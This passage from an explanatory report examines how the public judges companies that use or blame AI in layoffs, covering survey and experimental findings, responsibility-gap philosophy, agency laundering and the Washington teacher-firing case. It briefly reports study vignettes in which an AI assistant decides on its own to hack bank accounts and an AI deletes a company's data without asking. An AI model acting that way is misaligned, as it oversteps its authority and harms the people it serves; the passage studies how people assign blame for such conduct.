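In the dismissal experiment, people condemned FloCos about 0.4 standard deviations more, and praised it about 0.7 less, when it chose the biased version. (The paper gives 0.7 for both, but that doesn't match the averages it reports for condemnation.) People who condemned the company were more inclined to criticise it to others, and those who praised it were more inclined to speak well of it.

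The feelings were mild, though, with no average reaching 3 out of 7 even when FloCos had knowingly chosen software that put women at a disadvantage. This may be partly because the company was imaginary. But participants also knew that the company had turned down a less biased version. Real customers rarely find that out, and without a lawsuit or a journalist's investigation, most would have no reason to condemn the choice.

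FloCos used an algorithm in every version of the experiment, so the results can't show whether people would have preferred a human manager. Much of the condemnation was probably about sex discrimination, and a human manager who kept men over equally good women would presumably be condemned too.

The last hiring experiment, with 261 people, tested how much accuracy onlookers would give up for equal treatment. When 90% of the people hired using the unbiased software had the right skills, participants praised the company clearly more for choosing that software than for choosing a biased version that was always right. When only 60% had the right skills, the gap in praise shrank to 0.4 points and could have been due to chance. In both cases, participants condemned the company more for choosing the biased version. A company may therefore get little credit for treating men and women equally if its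 software is often wrong, but still be criticized if it chooses more accurate software that is biased.

Vancompernolle Vromman and colleagues did not test different levels of accuracy for dismissal. A bad hire costs the company money and denies a better applicant an opportunity, but a mistaken dismissal takes away a good worker's job. Onlookers might therefore be even less impressed by unbiased but inaccurate software when it decides whom to dismiss.

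### Jobs lost to machines and jobs moved abroad

When software replaces workers, onlookers have less reason to ask how the company chose whom to lay off and more reason to ask why it cut the jobs. *Collective Layoffs and Offshoring* (Granulo, Kranzbühler and colleagues, 2025), which reports the largest set of experiments on this question, found that consumers reacted more negatively to layoffs when the company was moving the jobs abroad than when it had other reasons, such as automation. The paper covers nine experiments with 5,568 people, 29,045 responses to layoffs in a large online community, and 1,261 layoff announcements in the European Union.

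Granulo and colleagues explain this with an unwritten social contract, under which people expect companies to support members of their own society. Moving jobs abroad seems to be an especially serious breach of that contract. Consistent with this, the extra anger about offshoring was stronger when the workers lived in the consumers' own country, when the company was domestic and when most of its customers were domestic. According to Knowledge at Wharton, an American company that lays off workers in Illinois and opens a plant in Vietnam would probably damage its reputation more than a Swiss multinational that did the same.

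These findings don't show that people approve of layoffs due to automation. Customers who would rate one company 2 out of 7 and another 3, for example, still dislike both. Puntoni, one of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton that any collective layoff violates the social contract.

It is also uncertain how far the results apply to AI. Knowledge at Wharton suggests that people see automating a plant as inevitable, or at least excusable, but see offshoring as a deliberate choice to put profits ahead of people. Onlookers can see a robot on a production line doing work that a person used to do. When a company cuts office jobs and says AI is the reason, outsiders usually can't see whether software has taken over the work. If a competitor with the same software keeps its staff, the layoffs also look less inevitable.

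### False claims about using AI

Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla studied what happens when customers learn that a company has misled them about whether it uses AI. They use "AI-washing" to mean either falsely claiming to use AI or falsely denying it. Their experiment concerned a health insurer, not layoffs. They asked 401 Americans to imagine shopping for insurance and finding a company that claimed either to use AI or not to. In the scenario, the customers fell ill some months later, and the company paid for less of their care than they had expected. They then learned whether AI had calculated their cover.

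The table shows average scores on scales from 1 to 7, with about 100 people in each row.

| What the insurer said and did | Opinion of the insurer | Likelihood of renewing | Feeling of betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said it used AI, and did | 2.49 | 2.04 | 5.06 |
| Said it used AI, but did not | 2.44 | 2.22 | 5.20 |
| Said it did not use AI, but did | 2.12 | 1.95 | 5.51 |
| Said it did not use AI, and did not | 3.39 | 3.06 | 4.37 |

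Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla conclude that a company damages itself by falsely denying that it uses AI, but that falsely claiming to use AI has no effect. They compared honest and dishonest insurers that made the same claim. Among insurers that said they didn't use AI, the dishonest one scored 1.27 points lower than the honest one, or almost one standard deviation. Honesty made little difference to the scores of insurers that said they did use AI.

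But a company deciding what to tell the public already knows whether it uses AI, so the relevant comparison is between telling the truth and lying about it. By that comparison, falsely claiming to use AI did more damage than falsely denying it. An insurer that did not use AI scored 3.39 if it said so and 2.44 if it falsely claimed to use it. An insurer that did use AI scored 2.49 if it said so and 2.12 if it denied it, and the denial made almost no difference to whether people would renew.

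The simplest explanation is that people disliked having AI involved in their health insurance. The insurer scored poorly whenever it used AI or claimed to, and lying about using it seems to have lowered its score only slightly more. Even the honest insurer that used no AI scored below the midpoint of the scale, because it too had paid for less than customers expected.

A company that blames AI for layoffs it made to save money is also overstating its use of AI. If its customers feel as the participants in the insurance experiment did, it could lose goodwill just by mentioning AI. The experiment is weak evidence for this because the insurer made its claim in a sales pitch, while a layoff announcement explains a harm. People may resent a false explanation more than exaggerated marketing, because it also hides the real reason for the layoffs, such as falling sales. But customers have less at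 stake in a stranger's layoff than in their own medical bills.

### Why companies blame AI

In a December 2025 survey of 1,000 US hiring managers, reported by HR Dive, 59% said their companies present layoffs or hiring slowdowns as driven by AI because stakeholders take this explanation better than financial constraints. Only 9% said AI had completely replaced certain roles, and 45% said it had had little or no impact on staffing levels.

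The survey is reasonable evidence that some companies exaggerate the role of AI, but the 59% figure is not a reliable estimate of how many do. It comes from Resume.org, a careers website with an interest in striking headlines about jobs. Only 17% of respondents said the description fitted their company exactly, and the other 42% said it fitted somewhat. Hiring managers may also not know why senior executives chose one explanation over another.

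"Stakeholders" could also mean customers, employees or investors, who want to hear different things. According to Axios' *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs* (2026), investors want proof that spending on AI is paying off, while employees don't want to hear that their leaders are thinking of replacing them. In 2024, the payments company Klarna said that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In 2025, Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said that AI had helped reduce the company's support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. Axios found that company leaders have more recently moved from boasting about how much labour AI can replace to giving more nuanced accounts of how it changes the workforce. When the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase cut about 700 jobs in May 2026, for example, its chief executive described plans to rebuild the company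 around smaller, "AI-native" teams.

The hiring managers could well be right about investors. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla cite reports that start-ups that mention AI attract 15% to 50% more investment than those that don't. Investors may also expect lower costs when a company says AI now does the work, whereas they may sell their shares if it says it has run short of money.

It is much less clear that the managers are right about customers. Granulo and colleagues found that automation provokes less anger than offshoring, but a company short of money must choose between blaming AI and admitting the shortage. No published experiment seems to have compared customers' reactions to the same layoffs under these two explanations. Researchers could easily run one by telling all participants that a firm was laying off ten support staff, telling one group that AI had taken over the work and another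 that sales had fallen, and then asking whether they would still buy from the firm. A third group could hear the AI explanation and then learn that it was false.

### How many layoffs do employers blame on AI?

Employers blamed AI for about a fifth of the job cuts they announced in the United States in the first eleven months of 2026. The usual source for such figures is a monthly count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. Blumenfeld (2026), *Challenger Report*, lists 692,510 announced cuts from January through November, including 75,321 in November. Employers attributed 142,393 of the cuts since January (21%) and 20,992 of the November cuts (28%) to AI, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on the count.

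The number of job cuts that employers blame on AI varies widely from month to month. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May, about 40% of that month's total, but for only 1,265 in October. The November figure was more than sixteen times higher than October's, and AI's ability to replace workers can't have improved that much in a month. A few large announcements could easily produce such a jump. Companies may also announce in one month cuts that they will make over several years. In November, for example, the household-goods maker Procter & Gamble said it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030.

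In Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), Andy Challenger, chief revenue officer of the firm that counts the layoffs, says that consumer goods makers and insurers now cite AI as a reason for layoffs, as well as technology companies. Customers are therefore increasingly likely to hear this explanation from companies whose products have nothing to do with AI.

Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out that the count relies on the reasons employers give, not on an independent measure of what caused each cut. If many employers exaggerate AI's role, the count overstates how many layoffs AI has caused. But such counts also leave out jobs that disappear without an announcement. Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. As Lichtenberg notes, their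 total excludes hiring freezes, unadvertised vacancies and teams that shrink as people leave. The true number of jobs lost to AI could therefore be higher or lower than employers report.

Some companies' claims that AI caused their layoffs are also hard to classify as true or false. Tom's Hardware describes a December 2025 Harvard Business Review survey of more than 1,000 executives. Only 2% said they had made large layoffs because of what AI was already doing, while more than 600 said they had laid people off in anticipation of what it would be able to do. These executives may sincerely believe that AI is the reason. But the work still has to be done in the meantime, and the remaining employees will know that AI isn't doing it yet.

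Companies may also cut jobs to pay for AI. Challenger argued in April that the money for these roles is going to AI whether or not AI is taking over the work, according to Lichtenberg. A company could then truthfully tell a support worker that she lost her job because of AI, even though no program can do her work. Customers might find that less excusable than replacing her with software that works, because the company chose to spend the money on AI instead of her wages. None of the experiments on layoffs or false claims seems to have tested these cases.

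### Do workers believe the explanation?

Workers often doubt their employer's explanation for layoffs, whether or not it mentions AI. In a Harris Poll survey for INTOO, which sells career services for laid-off staff, nearly 70% of workers said that "AI layoffs" are often an excuse for cutting costs, and 76% thought better management could have avoided most recent layoffs (Slack-Jorgensen, 2026, *The Majority of Employees See 'AI Layoffs' As an Excuse*). If employees see layoffs this way, blaming AI is unlikely to protect a company's reputation with them.

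Other workers suspect that AI played a part their employer has not mentioned. The 53% figure in the opening section comes from a survey of 1,000 US workers who had lost their jobs in the previous two years. It combines the 22% who said their employer had confirmed that AI or automation contributed with the 31% who only suspected it, according to CPA Practice Advisor. This belief was more common in technology, where 75% of laid-off workers believed AI had played a role and 39% said their employer had told them directly that AI or automation had replaced their role, according to Resume Genius' *AI Layoffs Report*.

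Resume Genius is another careers website with an interest in publicity. It says in its report that it could not check workers' suspicions when the employer had said nothing about AI. Technology workers' suspicions may be right more often because their employers use more AI, but these workers may also suspect AI more readily because they hear more about it.

A worker could reasonably doubt a company's claim that AI caused layoffs and also suspect that companies use AI without saying so. These findings come from surveys of different people on different questions. Someone whose employer blames the economy for her layoff may wonder whether a program ranked her. Her colleague in another department may be told that AI replaced him, and then learn that two former teammates have taken over his work.

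An employer could remove some of this doubt by stating whether software ranked the staff. If it says that AI has replaced jobs, it could also name the tasks that AI now does, so that remaining employees can check the claim against what they see every day. Human Resources Director writes that when a company cannot name the work its plan redesigns, the plan "looks a lot like plain cost cutting".

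## Is anyone responsible when an AI system fires someone?

A worker who knows that software ranked her may still not know whom to blame if the ranking was wrong. In nearly all dismissals today, at least one person or organisation is responsible, because people choose the software and decide what it measures and whether anyone checks the results. Some philosophers argue that there may be no one responsible when a system learns, because people may be unable to control or predict what it does. Their argument is weaker for firing than for the weapons and vehicles they mostly had in mind, but employers could still use it as an excuse.

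### The argument that nobody is to blame

Suppose a firm's ranking program updates its predictions as people join and leave. It has learned that warehouse staff who stop using the car park often resign soon afterwards, so it ranks a man lower when he starts cycling to work, and he loses his job. The developer never wrote a rule about parking, and the manager doesn't know that the program learned one.

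In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that nobody may be responsible in cases like this. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual passes control from the manufacturer to the operator. The operator is then responsible for what happens if the machine works as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it malfunctions. But a learning system changes its own rules during use. One of his examples is a lift that adapts to a building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented that failure.

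Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, added a detailed case against blaming the machine. Together, their argument runs as follows:

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and knew the relevant facts.
2. When a learning system causes harm, its makers and users may have had neither the control nor the knowledge.
3. The system itself is not a fit target for blame.
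4. So nobody may be to blame for some of the harm that learning systems cause.

This is the responsibility gap. To support the claim about lost control, Matthias compares ways of building software. Someone who writes a conventional program can inspect every line, so the programmer is responsible for any error. A neural network stores what it has learned as numbers that nobody can read as rules. A system that learns by trial and error while in use also has to make some mistakes to improve. People may also be unable to supervise it because it works too fast or has information they lack.

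Sparrow imagines an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He argues that it would be unfair to blame the programmers if they had warned the army about the weapon's limits or if it had learned to act in ways they couldn't predict. It would also be unfair to blame the commanding officer for a choice the weapon made itself. Blaming the weapon would make sense only if punishing it did, and he thinks only something that can suffer can be punished. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are too young to be blamed themselves.

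Sparrow concludes that using autonomous weapons would be unethical. Matthias thinks that society can't give up learning systems, because simpler programs can't handle tasks such as traffic control and planetary exploration. That reason doesn't apply to dismissals, because employers dismissed workers for centuries without learning systems. If using a learning system meant that nobody could answer for a wrongful dismissal, the employer could choose not to use it.

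### Anger without a target, and other gaps

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), Danaher cites evidence that people who suffer harm look for a culprit who deserves punishment, and that people will punish wrongdoers even when doing so leaves them worse off. If a robot causes the harm, and neither the robot nor its makers deserve punishment, the desire to punish has no proper target. Danaher calls this mismatch a retribution gap.

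Danaher thinks lawmakers would find a gap in punishment harder to close than a gap in compensation. They could make companies pay regardless of fault, but money alone often doesn't satisfy people. After the 2008 financial crisis, for example, many wanted individual bankers to suffer, as well as the banks. Danaher warns that people who have no one they can rightly punish may turn on a scapegoat or lose faith in the law.

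It is uncertain how far this applies to firing. Danaher was writing about crimes, and most wrongful dismissals are not crimes. His argument also assumes that people stay angry when a machine harms them. The workers in Corgnet's laboratory reacted less negatively when an algorithm dismissed them than when a human boss did, so some of the anger may never arise.

Danaher (2022) later argued in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that responsibility gaps are sometimes welcome. Employers might well welcome one, since it would spare them blame for a system they chose.

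In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that Matthias identified only one of four related problems. The table applies all four to dismissals.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | Everyone involved in a wrongful dismissal has a legitimate excuse |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the decision to the people it affects | A manager can't tell a worker why the program ranked her so low |
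| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its decision to citizens | A city fires staff using a contractor's secret software |
| Active responsibility | People who know they have a duty to prevent harm, and who are able and willing to do so | The employer assumes that the supplier checks for errors, and the supplier assumes that the employer does |

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that these gaps can arise without any machine learning. In a large organisation, many people may each contribute a little to a harm, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. When the woman in the warehouse lost her job over a typing error, the clerk had made an honest mistake, the supplier's program had not flagged an unlikely attendance figure, and the manager had trusted the list. The clerk, the supplier and the manager each have some excuse, even if the program used a fixed formula.

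### Does the employer really lack control?

The most direct reply to Matthias and Sparrow is that the people who use a learning system do have control and knowledge. An employer may be unable to predict which workers the program will select, but it chose the program, the data and the number of jobs to cut. It can also find out roughly how often the program is wrong. If the program misjudges 3% of workers and the firm applies it to 1,000 people, the firm should expect about 30 mistakes.

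Matthias does not think such statistics settle who is responsible, because they can't prevent a particular error. But an employer that accepts 30 mistakes without trying to find them has made a choice that it can explain and others can criticise. Sparrow himself accepts a similar point about existing weapons. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire knows that some shells may land in the wrong place and is responsible for taking that risk. Sparrow thinks this reasoning fails only when a weapon truly chooses its own targets.

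Employers also have more time than soldiers. Sparrow expects armies to remove human oversight partly because air combat may soon require decisions faster than people can make them. An employer can usually wait a week while someone checks a layoff list. If nobody in the firm controls who loses their job, it is usually because the firm gave up that control.

Even so, a careful employer could make a mistake for which nobody deserves blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a reply by Simpson and Müller, who accept that such cases exist but deny that they are a moral problem. Bridges occasionally collapse even though engineers took every reasonable precaution, and society accepts this if the risks are as low as feasible and nobody bears an unfair share of them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that nobody has yet settled what counts as reasonable care with AI. The objection is fair for self-driving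 cars, but some precautions against wrongful dismissal are obvious, such as checking attendance records and listening to workers before firing them.

Another reply is that Matthias and Sparrow look for control and knowledge only in individuals, but an organisation can also have both. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, find it plausible that groups can be responsible, since people resent companies as well as individuals, and companies can have reasons for what they do. On this view, the warehouse firm could be to blame for having no way to catch typing errors, even if the clerk, the supplier and the manager all have good excuses. Schulzke's related answer to Sparrow, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, is to settle who is responsible within the military chain of command.

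Danaher's point about the bankers counts against holding only the organisation responsible, because people may still want a particular person to answer for what happened. But a company can at least give the worker her job back, compensate her and change its procedures, while an individual clerk or manager may not have the power to do all of that.

A more radical reply is that responsibility does not always require control, because people can take responsibility for things they did not control. Danaher discusses a version in which companies that release autonomous robots accept responsibility in advance for what the robots do, much as commanders answer for their troops. Before running a layoff program, a director could likewise promise to answer for every name on the list.

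Danaher's main worry is that this could lead to unjust punishment. After the Second World War, the Allies executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for crimes his troops had committed in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about them. The worry is less serious if taking responsibility means only explaining mistakes and putting them right, because a director can accept those duties without being at fault. Her promise would therefore help with the lack of explanations, but it would not satisfy people who want a culprit.

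Few people argue that the software itself deserves the blame, but people do sometimes blame machines. Danaher warns that manufacturers could take advantage of this by making robots seem more human. An employer could do the same by giving an AI manager a name and a face.

### Scapegoats and excuses

Even when someone is responsible, the blame may fall on the wrong person. Madeleine Elish calls one form of this a "moral crumple zone," after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. As Rubel and colleagues describe her idea, a person who had a role in an automated system takes blame that belongs elsewhere, which protects the larger system.

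The manager who has five minutes to approve the layoff list is in this position because her signature is on it. Rubel and colleagues also cite Ben Wagner, who argues that people in such roles can be responsible but have little power to act, because they lack time or training or are used to approving whatever the system produces. If the woman in the warehouse blames only this manager, the executives who designed the review escape her anger.

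Rubel, Castro and Pham worry more about people who have control and hide it. They call this agency laundering, by analogy with criminals who mix illegal money with legal income to hide where it came from. In their 2021 definition, a person or organisation launders its agency when five conditions hold:

1. It is morally responsible for some matter, such as who loses their job.
2. It gives a process, a person or another organisation a part in causing the outcome.
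3. It implies or claims that this process, person or organisation has qualities such as neutrality or reliability.
4. This obscures how far it caused the outcome itself.
5. As a result, it fails to account properly for something it is responsible for.

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2020), in *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons*, describe a business owner who wants to replace her older, better-paid employees with contractors. She hires a consultant who she knows will recommend this, then points to the report when employees complain. Whether or not the layoffs are justified, the employees can't question her real reasons if they think the idea came from an impartial expert. She could do the same with software by choosing criteria she knows will rank older staff lowest.

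People can delegate decisions without laundering their agency. In an example from the 2021 paper, a university department head who wants to abolish a subject hands the decision to a committee, knowing how it will vote. He is laundering his agency if he chose the members to get that result and avoid complaints, but not if he set up the committee because he believes the department should decide together, even if he expects the same vote. Similarly, an employer would be delegating honestly if it used software to prevent favouritism and openly explained why it chose the criteria.

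Rubel and colleagues find laundering in decisions about pay too. Uber's app prompts drivers to work when it predicts high demand and higher fares. But if enough drivers respond, the shortage of drivers ends and the extra pay disappears. Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, said, "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price." Rubel and colleagues object that Uber designed the pricing system and sent the prompts that made higher fares less likely. They don't object in the same way to messages reminding drivers how close they are to an earnings goal, because Uber's role in those is clear.

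A company can launder its agency and create a scapegoat at the same time. Rubel and colleagues point out that a human reviewer can hide an organisation's role as well as a machine can. The executives in the warehouse firm could say a manager approved every name, while the manager says she relied on the software. A company can also misuse the responsibility gap by claiming that its system was too complex for anyone to predict. To tell whether the gap is real or an excuse, an outsider would need to know what the company tested before using the system and whether it could have kept more control.

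### Teachers fired by score in Washington

Public schools in Washington, DC, used a scoring system called IMPACT to identify and remove ineffective teachers. According to Rubel and colleagues' 2020 paper, teachers who scored in roughly the bottom 2% lost their jobs in 2010, as did those in roughly the bottom 5% in 2011. A large part of a teacher's score could come from a "value-added" measure, which used pupils' annual test results to estimate how much the teacher had contributed to their progress.

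People designed IMPACT and decided how much weight to give the tests, although Rubel and colleagues don't name the officials who did so. The score followed strictly from the measurements, and nothing in the paper's description suggests that the system rewrote its own rules. Matthias's argument therefore doesn't apply to this case, since he holds programmers responsible for errors in conventional software.

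A teacher could also get a misleading score without any programming error. The American Statistical Association warned in 2014 that value-added scores have large margins of error, which make rankings of teachers unstable even under the best conditions. This instability is a more serious problem than the association's other observation, that most studies attribute only 1% to 14% of the variation in pupils' test scores to teachers. The low percentage does not establish Rubel and colleagues' conclusion that the rankings mostly reflect things other than teaching, because value-added measures are meant to separate the teacher's contribution from everything else.

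Suppose a school system ranks 1,000 teachers and fires the 50 with the lowest scores, and that chance affects the scores as much as real differences in teaching do. If both follow a bell curve, only about 20 of the 50 would be among the 50 weakest teachers. The other 30 would have kept their jobs under an accurate ranking, though most of them would be below average. Anyone who knew the scores' margin of error could predict many such mistakes, but not which teachers they would affect.

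It is less clear what officials in Washington knew. The statisticians' warning came after the firings of 2010 and 2011, so officials couldn't have been ignoring it then. But a 2011 news report described a letter in which Alyson Perschke, a fourth-grade teacher, complained to Chancellor Kaya Henderson, the head of the school system, that the value-added measures were "unreliable and insubstantial". One teacher's complaint doesn't establish an error rate, but it was a reason to investigate. By Sparrow's reasoning about weapons with known limits, officials who kept using the scores after learning how unreliable they were would be responsible for the risk. Officials could also be at fault if they never asked how reliable the scores were.

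It is also unclear from Perschke's case who could overrule a score. She did so well when evaluators watched her teach that they asked to film her as an example to others, but her value-added score pulled her overall rating down to average. She was complaining about a rating rather than a firing, and Rubel and colleagues do not describe what power principals or the chancellor had to change a result. If principals had to deliver the news of firings they could not prevent, they could easily have become a moral crumple zone.

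The fired teachers may have been in a similar position, although this stretches Elish's idea. IMPACT rated fewer teachers as high performing in the city's poorest ward, where 88% of pupils were from low-income families, than in its wealthiest, where nearly a quarter were. These figures can't show whether the teaching was worse in the poorest ward or whether the scores counted the effects of poverty against teachers. If the scores did, teachers took the blame for problems they did not cause and could not solve.

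Rubel and colleagues apply the idea of agency laundering to a similar system in Houston, Texas, where more is known about who could correct a score. A court found that the scores were the only basis for removing teachers the system had rated ineffective. The software company treated its methods as trade secrets, so neither the teachers nor the school district could inspect them. The district could have ordered corrections to mistakes in individual scores, but it refused because it would have had to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might have changed other teachers' results.

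When teachers challenged the system, the Houston district defended it as a reliable measure of pupils' progress. Rubel and colleagues consider this laundering because a measure of how much pupils learned doesn't show how much their teacher contributed. A teacher who was told she had lost her job for being "ineffective" didn't get the real explanation, that the district had chosen to act on a score that might be wrong.

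The case for laundering in Washington is less complete. The first three conditions seem to hold, because the school system had the authority to fire teachers, gave IMPACT a large part in the decision and presented it as objective. Whether officials also hid their own role depends on how they answered the teachers who objected. They hid it if they said only that the score had identified a bad teacher. But if they said that they had chosen the measure, knew it would misjudge some good teachers and thought the benefit to pupils was worth it, they were taking responsibility for the decision, even if it was a bad one.

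## How do people divide blame among the AI system, its makers and its users?

When an AI system harms someone, people usually blame several parties. They tend to put the most blame on the company that built the system or the one that used it, but many also blame the system itself. It is harder to tell whether people who blame the system blame others less as a result. Some researchers use scales on which participants can blame one party more only by blaming another less, so the results can show a shift of blame that participants didn't intend.

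Participants in these experiments readily blamed someone for what a learning system did, though philosophers may doubt that anyone is to blame. Only one of the experiments is about employment, specifically hiring. The rest are about medicine, farming, bail, bank fraud, lending and harm caused by chatbots, so applying any of them to dismissals involves some guesswork.

### A hiring system rejects a woman

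Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, asked 209 Americans to read about Taylor, a recent graduate who applied for a job as a software developer at Systemy, a firm that used an AI system to decide whom to hire. The system rejected her. Some participants read a rejection email that gave no reason. Others read that the system had rejected her because she lacked experience, or because she was a woman.

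Participants then rated how much blame the AI system, its developer and Systemy each deserved, from 0 (none) to 6 (extreme). Each party had its own scale, so participants could give all three a high rating. The table gives the average ratings.

| Reason in the email | AI system | Developer | Systemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.25 | 3.51 | 3.91 |
| She lacked experience | 2.68 | 3.78 | 3.90 |
| She was a woman | 3.18 | 5.25 | 5.07 |

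Compared with giving no reason, giving the openly sexist reason raised blame for the developer by 1.7 points and for Systemy by 1.2, but barely changed blame for the AI system. The ordinary reason made no clear difference to how much anyone was blamed. These results give little support, at least as a prediction about whom people blame, to some scholars' argument that AI systems should explain their decisions, partly so that the humans behind the systems remain responsible.

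The sexist email is unrealistic, because no sensible employer would admit to breaking the law. But Lima and colleagues found much the same pattern in a hospital experiment where the system sometimes used a patient's race, which doctors may lawfully consider in some kidney cases.

In two hospital experiments by Lima and colleagues, an AI system wrongly told a patient with serious symptoms to wait. After eight hours, the patient either received medication or died. Participants blamed everyone more when the patient died, but blame of the hospital rose most, from 4.40 to 5.16 in the first experiment. The researchers suggest that people blame developers mainly for how a system decides and users mainly for the harm it does, because that is what each can control. If so, people might blame an employer more for a dismissal than they blamed Systemy for turning down an applicant, which participants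 considered only moderately harmful.

The AI system received middling blame on average, but participants disagreed a lot about how much it deserved. In all three experiments, participants explained their ratings, and the researchers sorted the explanations into groups. People who wrote that software can't be to blame gave the system about 1.4 points less blame than others did, while people who stressed its part in the decision gave it about 1.8 points more. This second group still blamed the firm or hospital about as much as others did, and blamed the developer slightly more, by 0.3 points.

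In these experiments, people seem to have blamed the AI system in addition to the people behind it. The evidence is only a correlation, however, and some people give everyone high blame scores, which could hide a real shift of blame from the developer to the AI system.

People can also blame a system without thinking it was the system's job to get the decision right. Participants rated the AI system's responsibility for making sure the decision about Taylor was correct at 2.66, compared with 4.10 for the developer and 4.03 for Systemy. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) had found something similar for bail decisions. Its participants blamed AI and human decision-makers about equally, but gave the humans more of the duty to protect defendants and the public.

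The hiring experiment had no version in which a human recruiter rejected Taylor, so it can't show whether people would have blamed Systemy more or less if it had not used AI.

### Why blame a machine at all?

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) summarises an account of how people decide whom to blame, proposed by the psychologist Bertram Malle and two colleagues. In this account, people first ask whether someone caused the harm and whether they did so on purpose. If the harm was intentional, people consider the person's reasons. If it was accidental, they ask whether the person had a duty to prevent it and could have done so.

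On this account, the clerk who mistyped the warehouse worker's attendance deserves some blame, because the clerk had a duty to type carefully and could have checked the figure. The ranking program deserves some only if a program can have a duty to notice that a score looks wrong, and people disagree about whether it can.

Nguyen and colleagues found this disagreement when they asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of harm involving AI. In one case, an AI system deleted a business's data. One participant put 65% of the fault on the system because it hadn't checked with anyone first. Another gave it 35%, reasoning that the system could delete files only if the company that provided it had set it up that way.

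The researchers also tested how well Malle's account predicts how participants divide fault between people and companies. Participants answered yes-or-no questions about whether each party had caused the harm, had a duty to prevent it and could have prevented it. When the answers implied that one party was more at fault than another, participants gave that party at least as large a share in 84% of comparisons, compared with 58% if the same shares had been assigned at random. When two parties had identical answers, their shares were within ten points of each other only 37% of the time, compared with 27% at random. The account is fairly good at predicting who gets more blame but poor at predicting how much.

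*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) tested whether people judge a robot by the same standards as a human. Each of the 513 American participants read one version of a story about Jarvis, who manages a farm's potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that makes its own decisions, and did or did not know about the pollution. Either the season was dry and many people fell ill, or it rained so much that nobody did. Participants rated how much blame Jarvis deserved on a scale from 1 to 7.

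Jarvis's knowledge affected people's judgments far more than whether Jarvis was a robot or an employee. Participants were also about as willing to say that the robot "knew" about the pollution as they were to say it of the employee. When Stuart and Kneer offered more cautious wording, such as "had information", people did not prefer it for the robot. Many people therefore seem willing to credit a machine with the kind of knowledge that makes a human blameworthy.

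When people fell ill, the robot got less blame than the employee or the company. Oddly, it also got less blame when people fell ill than when the rain prevented any harm. Stuart and Kneer favor the explanation that real harm makes people look for a human who is truly responsible. The results are only weak evidence that people would look past the software to the employer when a dismissal does serious damage. The difference between the harmful and harmless outcomes was barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution, and not significant when it didn't. In the hospital experiments, participants blamed the AI system more when the patient died. Stuart and Kneer's participants also couldn't rate anyone except Jarvis, so it is unclear who, if anyone, they blamed instead.

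### Adding the developer to the story

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) studied how people judge the causes of a bank hack. In the basic story, Henry Brown asks an AI assistant to "generate money quickly", and the assistant decides on its own to hack bank accounts. Participants rated how much Brown and the AI each caused the losses and how much blame each deserved, on separate scales from 0 to 100.

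They blamed the AI more than Brown, by 74 points to 50. When Brown explicitly told the AI to break into the accounts, they blamed Brown more, by 87 points to 47. Blame thus depended heavily on who had chosen the harmful method. Similarly, people would probably blame an employer far more for telling a program to pick the oldest staff for dismissal than for asking it to find savings and failing to notice that it had chosen the oldest staff.

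In a later experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had not tested the AI's security properly. In another, they left out the developer and described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. The table shows average blame in the versions where Brown only asked for money.

| Version of the story | Brown | AI system | Developer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
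| Brown and the AI | 49.7 | 73.8 | – | 123.5 |
| With a developer | 36.4 | 68.5 | 82.2 | 187.1 |
| With the AI in two parts | 28.2 | 69.9 (model) and 79.3 (tool) | – | 177.4 |

The developer received 82 points of blame, but Brown's blame fell by only 13 points and the AI's by only 5, so most of the developer's blame was added to the total rather than taken from the other two. Ratings of how much each had caused the losses also fell, from 51 to 38 for Brown and from 80 to 73 for the AI. Brown's ratings fell even though the new version gave people another reason to blame him, because he went grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised.

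Carro and Lagnado's data don't establish their conclusion that adding a human to the story changes only how people judge the other humans. The drop in blame for Brown was only just significant and the smaller drop for the AI was not, but a direct test found no significant difference between the two drops. The researchers also compared people from separate experiments rather than randomly assigning them to hear about the developer. When Brown had ordered the hack himself, adding a developer did not reduce his blame at all.

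People blamed Brown even less when the AI was described as two parts, although this added no human to the story. If people react to dismissals in the same way, an employer could reduce the blame it receives by presenting its software as a series of separate products that each did part of the work.

### Amounts of blame and shares of blame

In the bank experiments, participants rated each party's blame on a separate scale, so the total could exceed 100. Other researchers make participants divide a fixed total. The choice of method affects the results.

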